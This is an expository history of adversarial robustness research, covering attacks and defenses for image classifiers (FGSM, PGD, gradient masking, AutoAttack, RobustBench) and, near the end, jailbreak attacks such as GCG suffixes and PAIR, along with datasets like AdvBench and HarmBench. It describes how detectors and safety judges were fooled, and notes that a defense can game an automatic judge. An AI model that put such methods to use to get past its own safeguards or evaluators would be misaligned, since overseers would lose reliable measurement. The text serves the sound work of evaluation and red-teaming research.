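Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds an adversarial example in one step. It is easiest to follow on a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "7" and a negative one means "3", and take an image of a 7 with only four pixels:

pixels x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4)

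weights w = (1, −2, 1, −1)

score s = 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the answer is "7"

The attacker wants to increase the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. For an image of a 7, a standard choice is L = log(1 + e^(−s)), which grows as the score falls. The gradient is the list of slopes that give the change in L for a tiny increase in each pixel. Here the slope for pixel i is −wᵢ/(1 + e^s), so the gradient is about (−0.43, 0.85, −0.43, 0.43). Since the rule limits every pixel separately, the attacker does best by moving each one as far as possible in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM therefore keeps only the signs of the slopes:

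x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L)

With ε = 0.1, the new image is (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5). Its score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier labels the image "3".

The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That sum grows with the number of pixels, which is why tiny changes to real images do so much damage. With ε at only 0.01, the attack shifts the four-pixel score by 0.05, but it would shift the score of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 9.8 if the weights had the same average absolute value. Random changes of 0.01 to the same image would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.35.

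Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The researchers concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like the linear classifier above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later contradicted this explanation, reporting that networks were much less linear in the direction of the FGSM step than in random directions.

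On a linear classifier, no other change within the limit does more damage than the FGSM step. On a network whose gradient changes as the image changes, one large step can miss the worst points. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a pixel past the limit, PGD moves it back to the limit. With ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.04, the first pixel in the example goes from 0.6 to 0.56, then to 0.52, and then to 0.50, because 0.48 is past the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the search from random points near the image and argued that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

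### CleverHans and Foolbox

By version 2.1.0, the CleverHans library contained eleven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and a slower but stronger search by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. A researcher supplied a model, some images and a value for ε, and the library returned the altered images. Papernot and colleagues gave an example sentence for reporting the result, in which a model classified 97.9% of test images correctly after FGSM with ε at 0.3. An author who followed this example would have reported results for only one attack, among the weakest in the library.

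Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) presented *Foolbox*, a rival library with more than 15 attacks that worked with six machine-learning frameworks. It looks for the smallest change that fools a model on each image, so the user doesn't have to choose ε in advance. Rauber and colleagues warned that this search can fail, which can easily make a model look robust when it isn't. They advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them found.

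The two libraries also saved researchers a lot of work, because attack code had often been unavailable or tied to one framework. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) still recommended both for making benchmarks comparable. By early 2018, testing a defense against PGD or a similar iterative attack was standard.

Testing a defense with an unmodified attack program falls between a static evaluation and an adaptive attack. The program computes new images from the gradient of the model under test, but nobody has adapted it to the particular defense. Many defenses of the period happened to interfere with the gradient the program relied on.

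### Gradient masking

Suppose the makers of the four-pixel classifier add a step that rounds every pixel to one decimal place before calculating the score. The image still scores 0.3. FGSM uses the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when a pixel's value changes very slightly. Here the gradient is zero, because 0.6001 rounds back to 0.6, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. PGD repeats the same calculation and also fails. The harness records an attack success rate of 0%.

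The classifier is as easy to fool as before. The image (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) is still within the limit, rounding doesn't alter it, and the classifier still calls it a 3. An attacker can find it by running FGSM on a copy of the classifier without the rounding step, or by keeping the rounding when calculating the score but ignoring it when calculating the slopes.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The defense hides the slope that the attack follows, but the adversarial examples remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defense's design can cause it. Some defenses contain an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. Others make random changes to the image or the network, so a slope calculated once is wrong the next time. A few run such long chains of calculations that the slopes shrink to nothing or become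 enormous. Attackers can respond by replacing the operation with a smooth approximation, averaging the slope over many random draws, or reformulating the problem to avoid the long chain.

They also listed warning signs that a reader could spot in a paper's results. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so if FGSM succeeds more often, PGD has got stuck. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. If there is no limit on how much an attacker can change an image, every classifier should fail. Mądry and colleagues had noticed a paper that reported 70% accuracy with ε at 0.7, although an attacker who can change each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn every image the same shade of gray.

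### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers. They first ran their own strong attack without adapting it to the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. One detector had caught 99% of the images made with FGSM or another simple attack. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless images.

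They then assumed an attacker who knew the detector and searched for images that would fool both the detector and the classifier. This attack defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

One of the failed detectors relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the margins of MNIST images, which are almost always completely blank until a typical attack leaves faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, so the detector had been picking up a quirk of MNIST, much as the one-byte detector had exploited a quirk of the DARPA data.

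The hardest detector to beat ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They found that they had combined the attack's two goals in a way that gradient descent handled badly. After they rewrote it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as on an undefended network. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the defense survived an adaptive attack, so even when the attacker knows everything about a defense, the quality of the evaluation depends on the effort put into the attack.

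Carlini and Wagner advised researchers not to test on FGSM alone, noting that its inventors had meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to be a strong attack. Like KDD Cup 99, FGSM had become a common test because it was convenient. Anyone could download the attacks, but seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those seven from the papers.

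### Nine defenses at ICLR 2018

The following year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses, accepted at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. They left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers without that access. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

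The table compares the accuracy under attack that some of the designers reported with the accuracy that remained afterwards. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Defense | Images | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
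| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to break up the linear behavior that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding has no useful slope, so they devised their own attack for it, trained a network against that attack, and reported 80% accuracy. Their paper also reported one of the warning signs, a drop to 67% accuracy on images prepared on a different network without access to the defended one. Athalye and colleagues calculated slopes from a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced accuracy to 30%.

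That is well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original figures made the combination look far better than adversarial training alone, when it was actually worse. Ranking the two defenses in the wrong order is a more serious error than inflating a score, and ordinary image-recognition benchmarks had ranked models in roughly the right order.

All nine papers argued that their defenses could resist adaptive attacks, but several teams had tried only weak versions. One team had tested its randomized defense with a single gradient step. The resizing-and-padding team had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it succeeded on every image.

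They recommended that every paper proposing a defense include an attack designed after the defense was final. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models later overlooked this lesson.

### Training on attacks

The two defenses that held up in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training. Earlier versions had failed because of when and how their designers computed the attacks.

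The simplest approach is to compute a set of adversarial examples once and train on it. One of the ten detectors worked this way. Its designers attacked an ordinary network and trained a second one to recognize the resulting examples. The second network caught 98.5% of new attacks on the first. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the second network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed kind of input, which a defender can learn to recognize. The attacker then only has to compute new examples on the new model.

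Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy avoided this by running FGSM on the current network throughout training. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested with the same attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large ε had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces such a limited variety of changes that a network can learn to recognize them.

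*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) identifies a subtler problem. Training rewards the network whenever the single FGSM step does little damage, which can happen because the network has become robust or because its gradients have become distorted so that the step leads to a harmless image. In experiments, even undefended models could easily classify FGSM examples computed on networks trained this way, which suggests that the attack had become weaker through unintended gradient masking. Single-step training takes much less computation than multi-step training, though, and *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) still proposed ways to repair it.

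Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as two nested problems:

choose the network's parameters θ to minimize the average over images of [ the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within ε ]

Here x is an image and y its correct label. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer one is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the network on the altered images. The network is never trained on a fixed set of attacks that it could memorize, and a search that recalculates its direction at every step is harder to mislead.

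This works only if PGD comes close to solving the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were always close together. They could not rule out points with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to, but they had good evidence that such points were hard to find. They also found that the network had to be large, because small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

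| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", published their code, and invited others to attack both networks. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues reported that nobody had yet broken the MNIST network within its perturbation limit despite many attempts, which was stronger evidence of robustness than any score against a library of attacks.

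The protection did not extend far past the limit. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply soon after ε exceeded 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, accuracy dropped to 0% even though the digit was still clearly readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network.

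PGD became the usual test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack, years after the stronger AutoAttack suite appeared.

### The dispute over small changes

Gilmer and colleagues made the more basic criticism that the rule limiting attacks to small changes had little to do with real attackers. They found this rule in well over fifty papers, many of which presented their defenses as security improvements. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make unnoticeable changes and found no convincing example.

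The most popular example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Real attackers who evade classifiers tend to make large, obvious changes. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

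The rule is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to notice, but it usually changes many pixel values by far more than ε.

They also described an attacker who submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses made this easier by reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the table above misclassified 12.7% of them, compared with 4.8% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. An attacker would need about eight attempts on average instead of 21.

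Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored the critique and co-invented FGSM, disagreed with this part in the paper itself. He argued that the frequency of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and FGSM finds an error near almost any image on most undefended models. A defense is then worth the lost accuracy only if attackers are present often enough. One defense in the paper broke even when an attacker was present 7.1% of the time.

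The main reply to the critique is that the field first needed a precise toy problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the FGSM paper was meant to provide one that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Mądry and colleagues likewise called robustness against well-defined attackers "an important stepping stone". Goodfellow defended research on small input changes as basic science that might help security later.

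The reply is right about precision. Athalye and colleagues could refute specific claims only because each paper had stated a numerical limit, and nobody could have refuted a promise to resist "realistic" changes in the same way. The other two expectations were less accurate. Evaluation was hard because finding the worst change within the limit is computationally intractable in general, and by mid-2018 Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than claimed. Gilmer and colleagues also observed that the best defenses were trained directly on the small-change measure and did not seem to work against other kinds of attack.

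Their survey is fairly good evidence that the field narrowed, because it counts papers and gives examples of real attacks that those papers neglected. But they selected papers that defended against restricted changes, so some of the uniformity came from the selection. Other researchers had studied spam and malware under more realistic assumptions for years, mostly without much contact with the new work. The narrowing therefore affected one fast-growing part of machine learning. The survey can't show how much of it the shared attack libraries caused, since the small-change rule was older than both libraries.

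## AutoAttack and RobustBench, 2019 to 2026

By the end of 2018, readers had good reason to doubt the reported results of new defenses. Researchers first tried to fix this with written advice on testing, and then with a stronger attack program that everyone could run in the same way.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues gave this advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The group included creators of FGSM, PGD, CleverHans and Foolbox, and they kept the text on GitHub so that others could improve it.

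"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" asks researchers who propose a defense to state a threat model precise enough for an experiment to disprove the defense's claims. Anyone who claims to have broken the defense has to stay within that threat model. The paper also asks researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. As in cryptography, the defender may keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it. The secret can be random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but not a fixed list of numbers added to every output, because an attacker can find that list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

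Carlini and colleagues considered the adaptive attack the most important part of a paper on a defense. They argued that running existing attacks at their default settings isn't enough, because their inventors tuned them on earlier defenses. They advised researchers to ask why those attacks might fail on the new defense, then change them accordingly. Carlini and Wagner had run an unadapted attack on ten detectors in 2017, but only because they wanted to show that some failed even this easy test. They later regretted not making that clear, and asked others to stop citing the experiment as a reason to test against attackers who don't know about the defense.

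The guidelines also defended the small-change rule, though they described it as "highly limited". A model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, since a real attacker can usually make small changes as well as large ones.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The paper examined thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only well-known techniques. Many of the defenses' authors had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

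One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All. A neural network passes an image through many layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. This defense keeps the k largest numbers in each list and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer outputs (0.50, 0.49, 0.10), the next layer receives (0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second number to 0.51, the next layer instead receives (0, 0.51, 0), and the network may give a completely different answer. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because it describes only what happens while the first number is still the largest.

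The designers had masked the gradient on purpose. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, they reported that the defense had 50.0% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training and 13.1% without it. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the original tests ran for only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted from another point. The original tests also included adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy of the network, but this is a weak test because two such copies can differ greatly internally. The designers did not try any attack that queries the defended network directly and ignores its gradients.

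Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss close to an image and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even though they had changed the input by no more than 0.1%. Because a gradient taken on one plateau gives no information about the next, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall direction. After 100 steps of this attack, the defense's accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without it. Adversarial training alone leaves accuracy above 40% on a similar network, so adding the defense had removed most of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

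Another of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and flagged it if the classifier's scores changed suspiciously. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. It relied on traits of the images that existing attack programs produce. PGD produces images about which the classifier is unusually confident, while attacks designed to find the smallest change stop just past the point where the answer flips. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the classifier gave it the same scores as an ordinary image of something else. A basic version of the detector caught 17% of these images, and none after the attackers also accounted for the noise. This comes close to benchmark overfitting, since the new images stayed within the same limit on the size of the change and differed mainly in lacking the traits the detector looked for.

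No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein automated as much of the work as they could in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They had found that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate their defenses poorly, which they blamed on having to adjust attacks by hand for every new defense.

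PGD's user must choose a step size. If the steps are too large, the search keeps jumping over the best points, and if they are too small, it stalls early. The best size differs between networks. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

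The usual loss function can fail as well. In the four-pixel classifier described earlier, every slope contains the factor 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the score. If someone multiplies all the weights by 1,000, the score of the example image rises from 0.3 to 300. The classifier gives the same answers as before and is just as easy to fool, but the factor falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using the standard number format for neural networks rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative cancels out the scale:

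loss = −(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If an image has scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the 5 is for the correct class, the new loss is −2/4 = −0.5. It stays at −0.5 if all three scores are multiplied by a thousand. One published network kept 79.67% accuracy when Auto-PGD used the standard loss, but only 41.16% when it used the new one.

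AutoAttack runs four attacks.

| Attack | How it searches |
| --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD, standard loss | Follows the gradient toward any wrong answer |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | Follows the gradient toward each of nine wrong answers in turn |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong answers |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores |

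A defense gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because defenses can disable particular attacks. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, FAB did not reduce accuracy, but Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it from 79.28% to 20.44% by itself.

AutoAttack has no settings to choose, so authors can't make their own defense look stronger by choosing them badly. Authors who tune an attack themselves have an obvious motive to stop when it fails rather than try another step size. Fixed settings also mean that two laboratories testing the same network should get nearly the same score.

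Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models that involved no randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for the other the difference was 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 of the 49 and more than 30 points lower for eight. It was also lower in all nine tests of randomized defenses.

The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255. All five defenses use some form of adversarial training.

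| Defense | Reported accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Original method of Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The 2017 method ranked last of the five on the reported figures but second under AutoAttack. Researchers who used the reported figures to choose which idea to develop further would have been badly misled.

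Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a "minimal test" for new defenses, not the ultimate attack. It can miss weaknesses that a person would find.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, created a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack as its standard test and accepted only models on which they expected it to work. A model had to have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output every time for the same image, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. The four-pixel classifier with rounding would fail the first condition. The three conditions largely match the causes of gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described in 2018.

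This partly reconciles AutoAttack with the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and colleagues agreed that defenses that don't meet the three conditions need attacks designed by hand. They admitted that excluding these defenses could bias the leaderboard, but preferred reliable scores to covering more defenses. They promised to relax the conditions if someone found a reliable standard way to test the excluded defenses.

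A leaderboard entry also requires a public paper and the trained model, which the organizers test themselves. The organizers may temporarily list a model using its authors' own AutoAttack results, but they mark the entry as unverified. Separate leaderboards cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Attacks may change each pixel by at most 8/255 on the first two and 4/255 on ImageNet. Another CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the total change to the image, and others measure accuracy on images with fog, blur and similar damage.

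The organizers also invited adaptive attacks. If an outside attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, they publish that accuracy in a separate column for the "best known" result. An earlier site, RobustML, depended entirely on such contributions and received too few. RobustBench still has the AutoAttack score when nobody contributes.

AutoAttack also flags results that may be too high. The flag appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, which is a version of one of the 2018 warning signs. The organizers added this check because of a k-Winners-Take-All network whose designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. The standard AutoAttack run exposed most of that overestimate, measuring 18.5%, but accuracy fell to 7.4% when the organizers restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once.

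Other attacks usually lowered the scores of leading models only slightly. In the 2021 version of the leaderboard, they lowered the top three CIFAR-10 scores by at most 0.06 points. This is fairly good evidence that these models had not merely overfitted to AutoAttack, although the additional attacks came from the defenses' own designers and were similar to AutoAttack.

Croce and colleagues also worried that new attacks might overfit to particular models. Researchers had been comparing new attacks on the same two public models, and the best attacks on one of them differed by only a few hundredths of a point. A researcher could gain that much by tuning an attack to one model. RobustBench offered more than 80 trained models for download so that researchers could compare attacks across many defenses.

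### Concentration on a few tests

RobustBench made progress measurable. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is 44% accurate. In the tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software, the leading model, from 2024, is 73.71% accurate. The gain comes from models that satisfy conditions designed to exclude false robustness. But Croce and colleagues observed in 2021 that the best entries were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved with extra data and better training procedures.

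Research also concentrated on a few tests. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on the four RobustBench leaderboards for adversarial attacks. Just over half were on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, and 89% were on leaderboards that limit the change per pixel. These figures don't show that RobustBench caused the concentration, because its organizers chose datasets and limits that were already common. They also exclude research that the leaderboards don't accept.

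Their plans are better evidence that the scope was hard to widen. In 2021 Croce and colleagues hoped to add leaderboards for changes to a few pixels, for combinations of kinds of change, and for kinds of change absent from a model's training. By 2026 they had added more realistic types of image damage, but none of those three. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the vast majority of research stayed with the narrow small-change problem, and that even this remains largely unsolved.

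A leaderboard ranked by accuracy under attack also makes it easy to overlook how much a defense reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models in the per-pixel track were 7.6 points less accurate on average. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy on unaltered images, but not that of a comparable undefended model.

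### Attacks outside the benchmark

As Gilmer and colleagues observed, adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten RobustBench models when the tests measured the size of a change in several ways instead of one. Several of these models rank below tenth in RobustBench's tables, although the paper describes the ten as the top of the leaderboard, so the figure may not apply to the current leaders.

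Some of these models also did badly when nobody was attacking them. Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The networks classified between 22% and 39% correctly, while an ordinary network managed 74.4%. Fog was an unusually bad case. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of image damage. One network trained against small per-pixel changes scored 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary network. A high rank on the main leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a particular change that the leaderboard doesn't test.

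*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly concludes that adversarial training has continued to withstand adaptive attacks, but that its protection "does not transfer across threat models" and it scales poorly to larger models. Some other defenses have mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only very small changes to the input and require a lot of computation.

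### The leaderboard in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the most recent models in RobustBench's tables were from 2024. The best ImageNet model had an accuracy of 59.68% under attack, even though the limit on how much an attack can change an image is half as large there as on CIFAR-10. Researchers still used the rankings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, identifies the models in its experiments by their RobustBench rank. But it leaves out the FAB attack and uses only a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a point higher than the official ones. This difference is too small to matter for most comparisons, but it is larger than some of the gaps between neighboring models on the leaderboard.

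The top of the CIFAR-10 table also shows why the column for other attacks is useful. Bunzel lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench's own table lists it second, with 73.10%. Another attack probably lowered the model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, which moved it to second place.

The best CIFAR-10 model still misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack, so the lack of new entries doesn't mean the problem was solved. Researchers may have submitted fewer models partly because many of them had moved on to language models.

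### Why the method does not carry over to language models

AutoAttack needs a clear definition of success, which the small-change rule provides for images. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such definition. Whether a response is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and people without specialist knowledge have trouble judging whether instructions for building a weapon would work.

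A defense can also exploit the automatic judges that most harnesses rely on. If it uses the harness's own judge to block harmful responses, the measured attack success rate will be zero, because the judge has already labeled every remaining response safe. This is true even if the judge misses many harmful responses.

There is also no agreed limit on the attacker's changes, since a jailbreaker can usually type anything. Some inputs are too trivial to count as attacks. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat harmful text they supplied learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues see no general standard for deciding which prompts should count.

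The second requirement is an efficient search. A program can change a pixel by a hundredth and follow the gradient, but words have no intermediate values, and replacing one can change a model's response unpredictably. AutoAttack uses at most roughly 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, on fairly small networks. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack on language models, needs 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one short string of text. They also found that skilled people routinely did better than the automated attacks then in use, whereas simple programs had broken image defenses far more effectively than any person could.

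Automated attacks on language models can succeed, as they did 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign. But Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defense, and they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. Their method is closer to that of Tramèr and colleagues than to running AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune.

RobustBench's entry rules would also be hard to apply to language models. Companies rarely share the weights of their leading models, and they may update those models without notice, so a score can refer to a system that no longer exists. Some common defenses alter the input at random, which RobustBench forbids.

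Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking in one respect, because a program can check whether an assistant sent an email or deleted a file. That check doesn't provide an efficient way to search for attacks, however. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, precisely defined problems, like the one the small-change rule once provided for images. They also defend research on loosely defined attacks when the possible harm is clear and immediate, as long as authors say which of the two purposes their work serves.

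## AdvBench, HarmBench and other jailbreak datasets, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who jailbreak chatbots first need a list of requests that a model ought to refuse, whereas those who attack image classifiers can start with any correctly labeled photograph. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published such a list, AdvBench, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, along with the code for an automated attack called GCG. Later researchers copied, trimmed and extended the list, and developed several of the best-known defenses in response to GCG.

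### AdvBench and GCG

GCG searches for a suffix, a short string that a user adds to the end of a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply. The suffix usually reads as gibberish.

Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and it also worked on 84% of 100 other requests. Suffixes optimized on small open models also worked on commercial ones. At least one of four suffixes succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but on only 2.1% to Claude 2.

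Zou and colleagues described AdvBench as a set of 500 harmful requests, but the version that others use has 520. A language model generated them, and many are near-copies of each other. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 are requests for bomb-making instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) grouped requests with the same meaning and counted only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench.

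The duplicates weaken the evidence that suffixes work on new requests. If the count of 58 distinct requests is right, at least 67 of the 125 requests in the Llama 2 experiment repeated another one in substance, and some of the 100 test requests probably repeated ones among the 25 used to optimize the suffix. Random splits of KDD Cup 99 had the same problem.

AdvBench is also narrow, since every request is a short instruction without a supporting document or image. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for 20 random AdvBench requests and found answers to half, so a model that complies may add little to what an attacker could already find. Some requests make little sense. Souly and colleagues cite one whose wording suggests that eco-terrorists want to damage the environment.

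Zou and colleagues wanted the list to contain requests that most models would refuse if asked directly, so that they could measure whether GCG changed the answer. They also expected that the list might need updating as developers changed what their models refuse.

### The datasets that followed

"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" (October 2023) introduced PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid duplicates. This subset became a common test. Running it takes little compute, but a score based on 50 requests is imprecise. If an attack succeeds on half of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points in each direction.

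By early 2024, jailbreak papers were hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in earlier work and showed that scoring a longer or shorter part of each response could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. They proposed HarmBench as a standard. Its 510 behaviors consist of 200 ordinary requests modeled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition, 100 with background text, 100 that ask for copyrighted material and 110 that include an image. It is also a complete attack harness, with 18 attack methods and a classifier for determining whether each attack worked.

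Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of HarmBench's behaviors for testing and told researchers not to tune attacks or defenses on them. Anyone can download those 410, so the rule works only if researchers choose to follow it. By contrast, the industry consortium MLCommons later kept test prompts for its own benchmark private.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller set of 100 behaviors and documents where each came from. AdvBench supplied 18%, HarmBench or the 2023 competition supplied 27%, and the other 55% were new. The benchmark also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch defenses that merely react to alarming words.

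| Dataset | Requests | Taken from or modeled on earlier sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 520 | – |
| PAIR subset | 50 | All from AdvBench |
| HarmBench | 510 | 200 modeled on earlier sets, including AdvBench |
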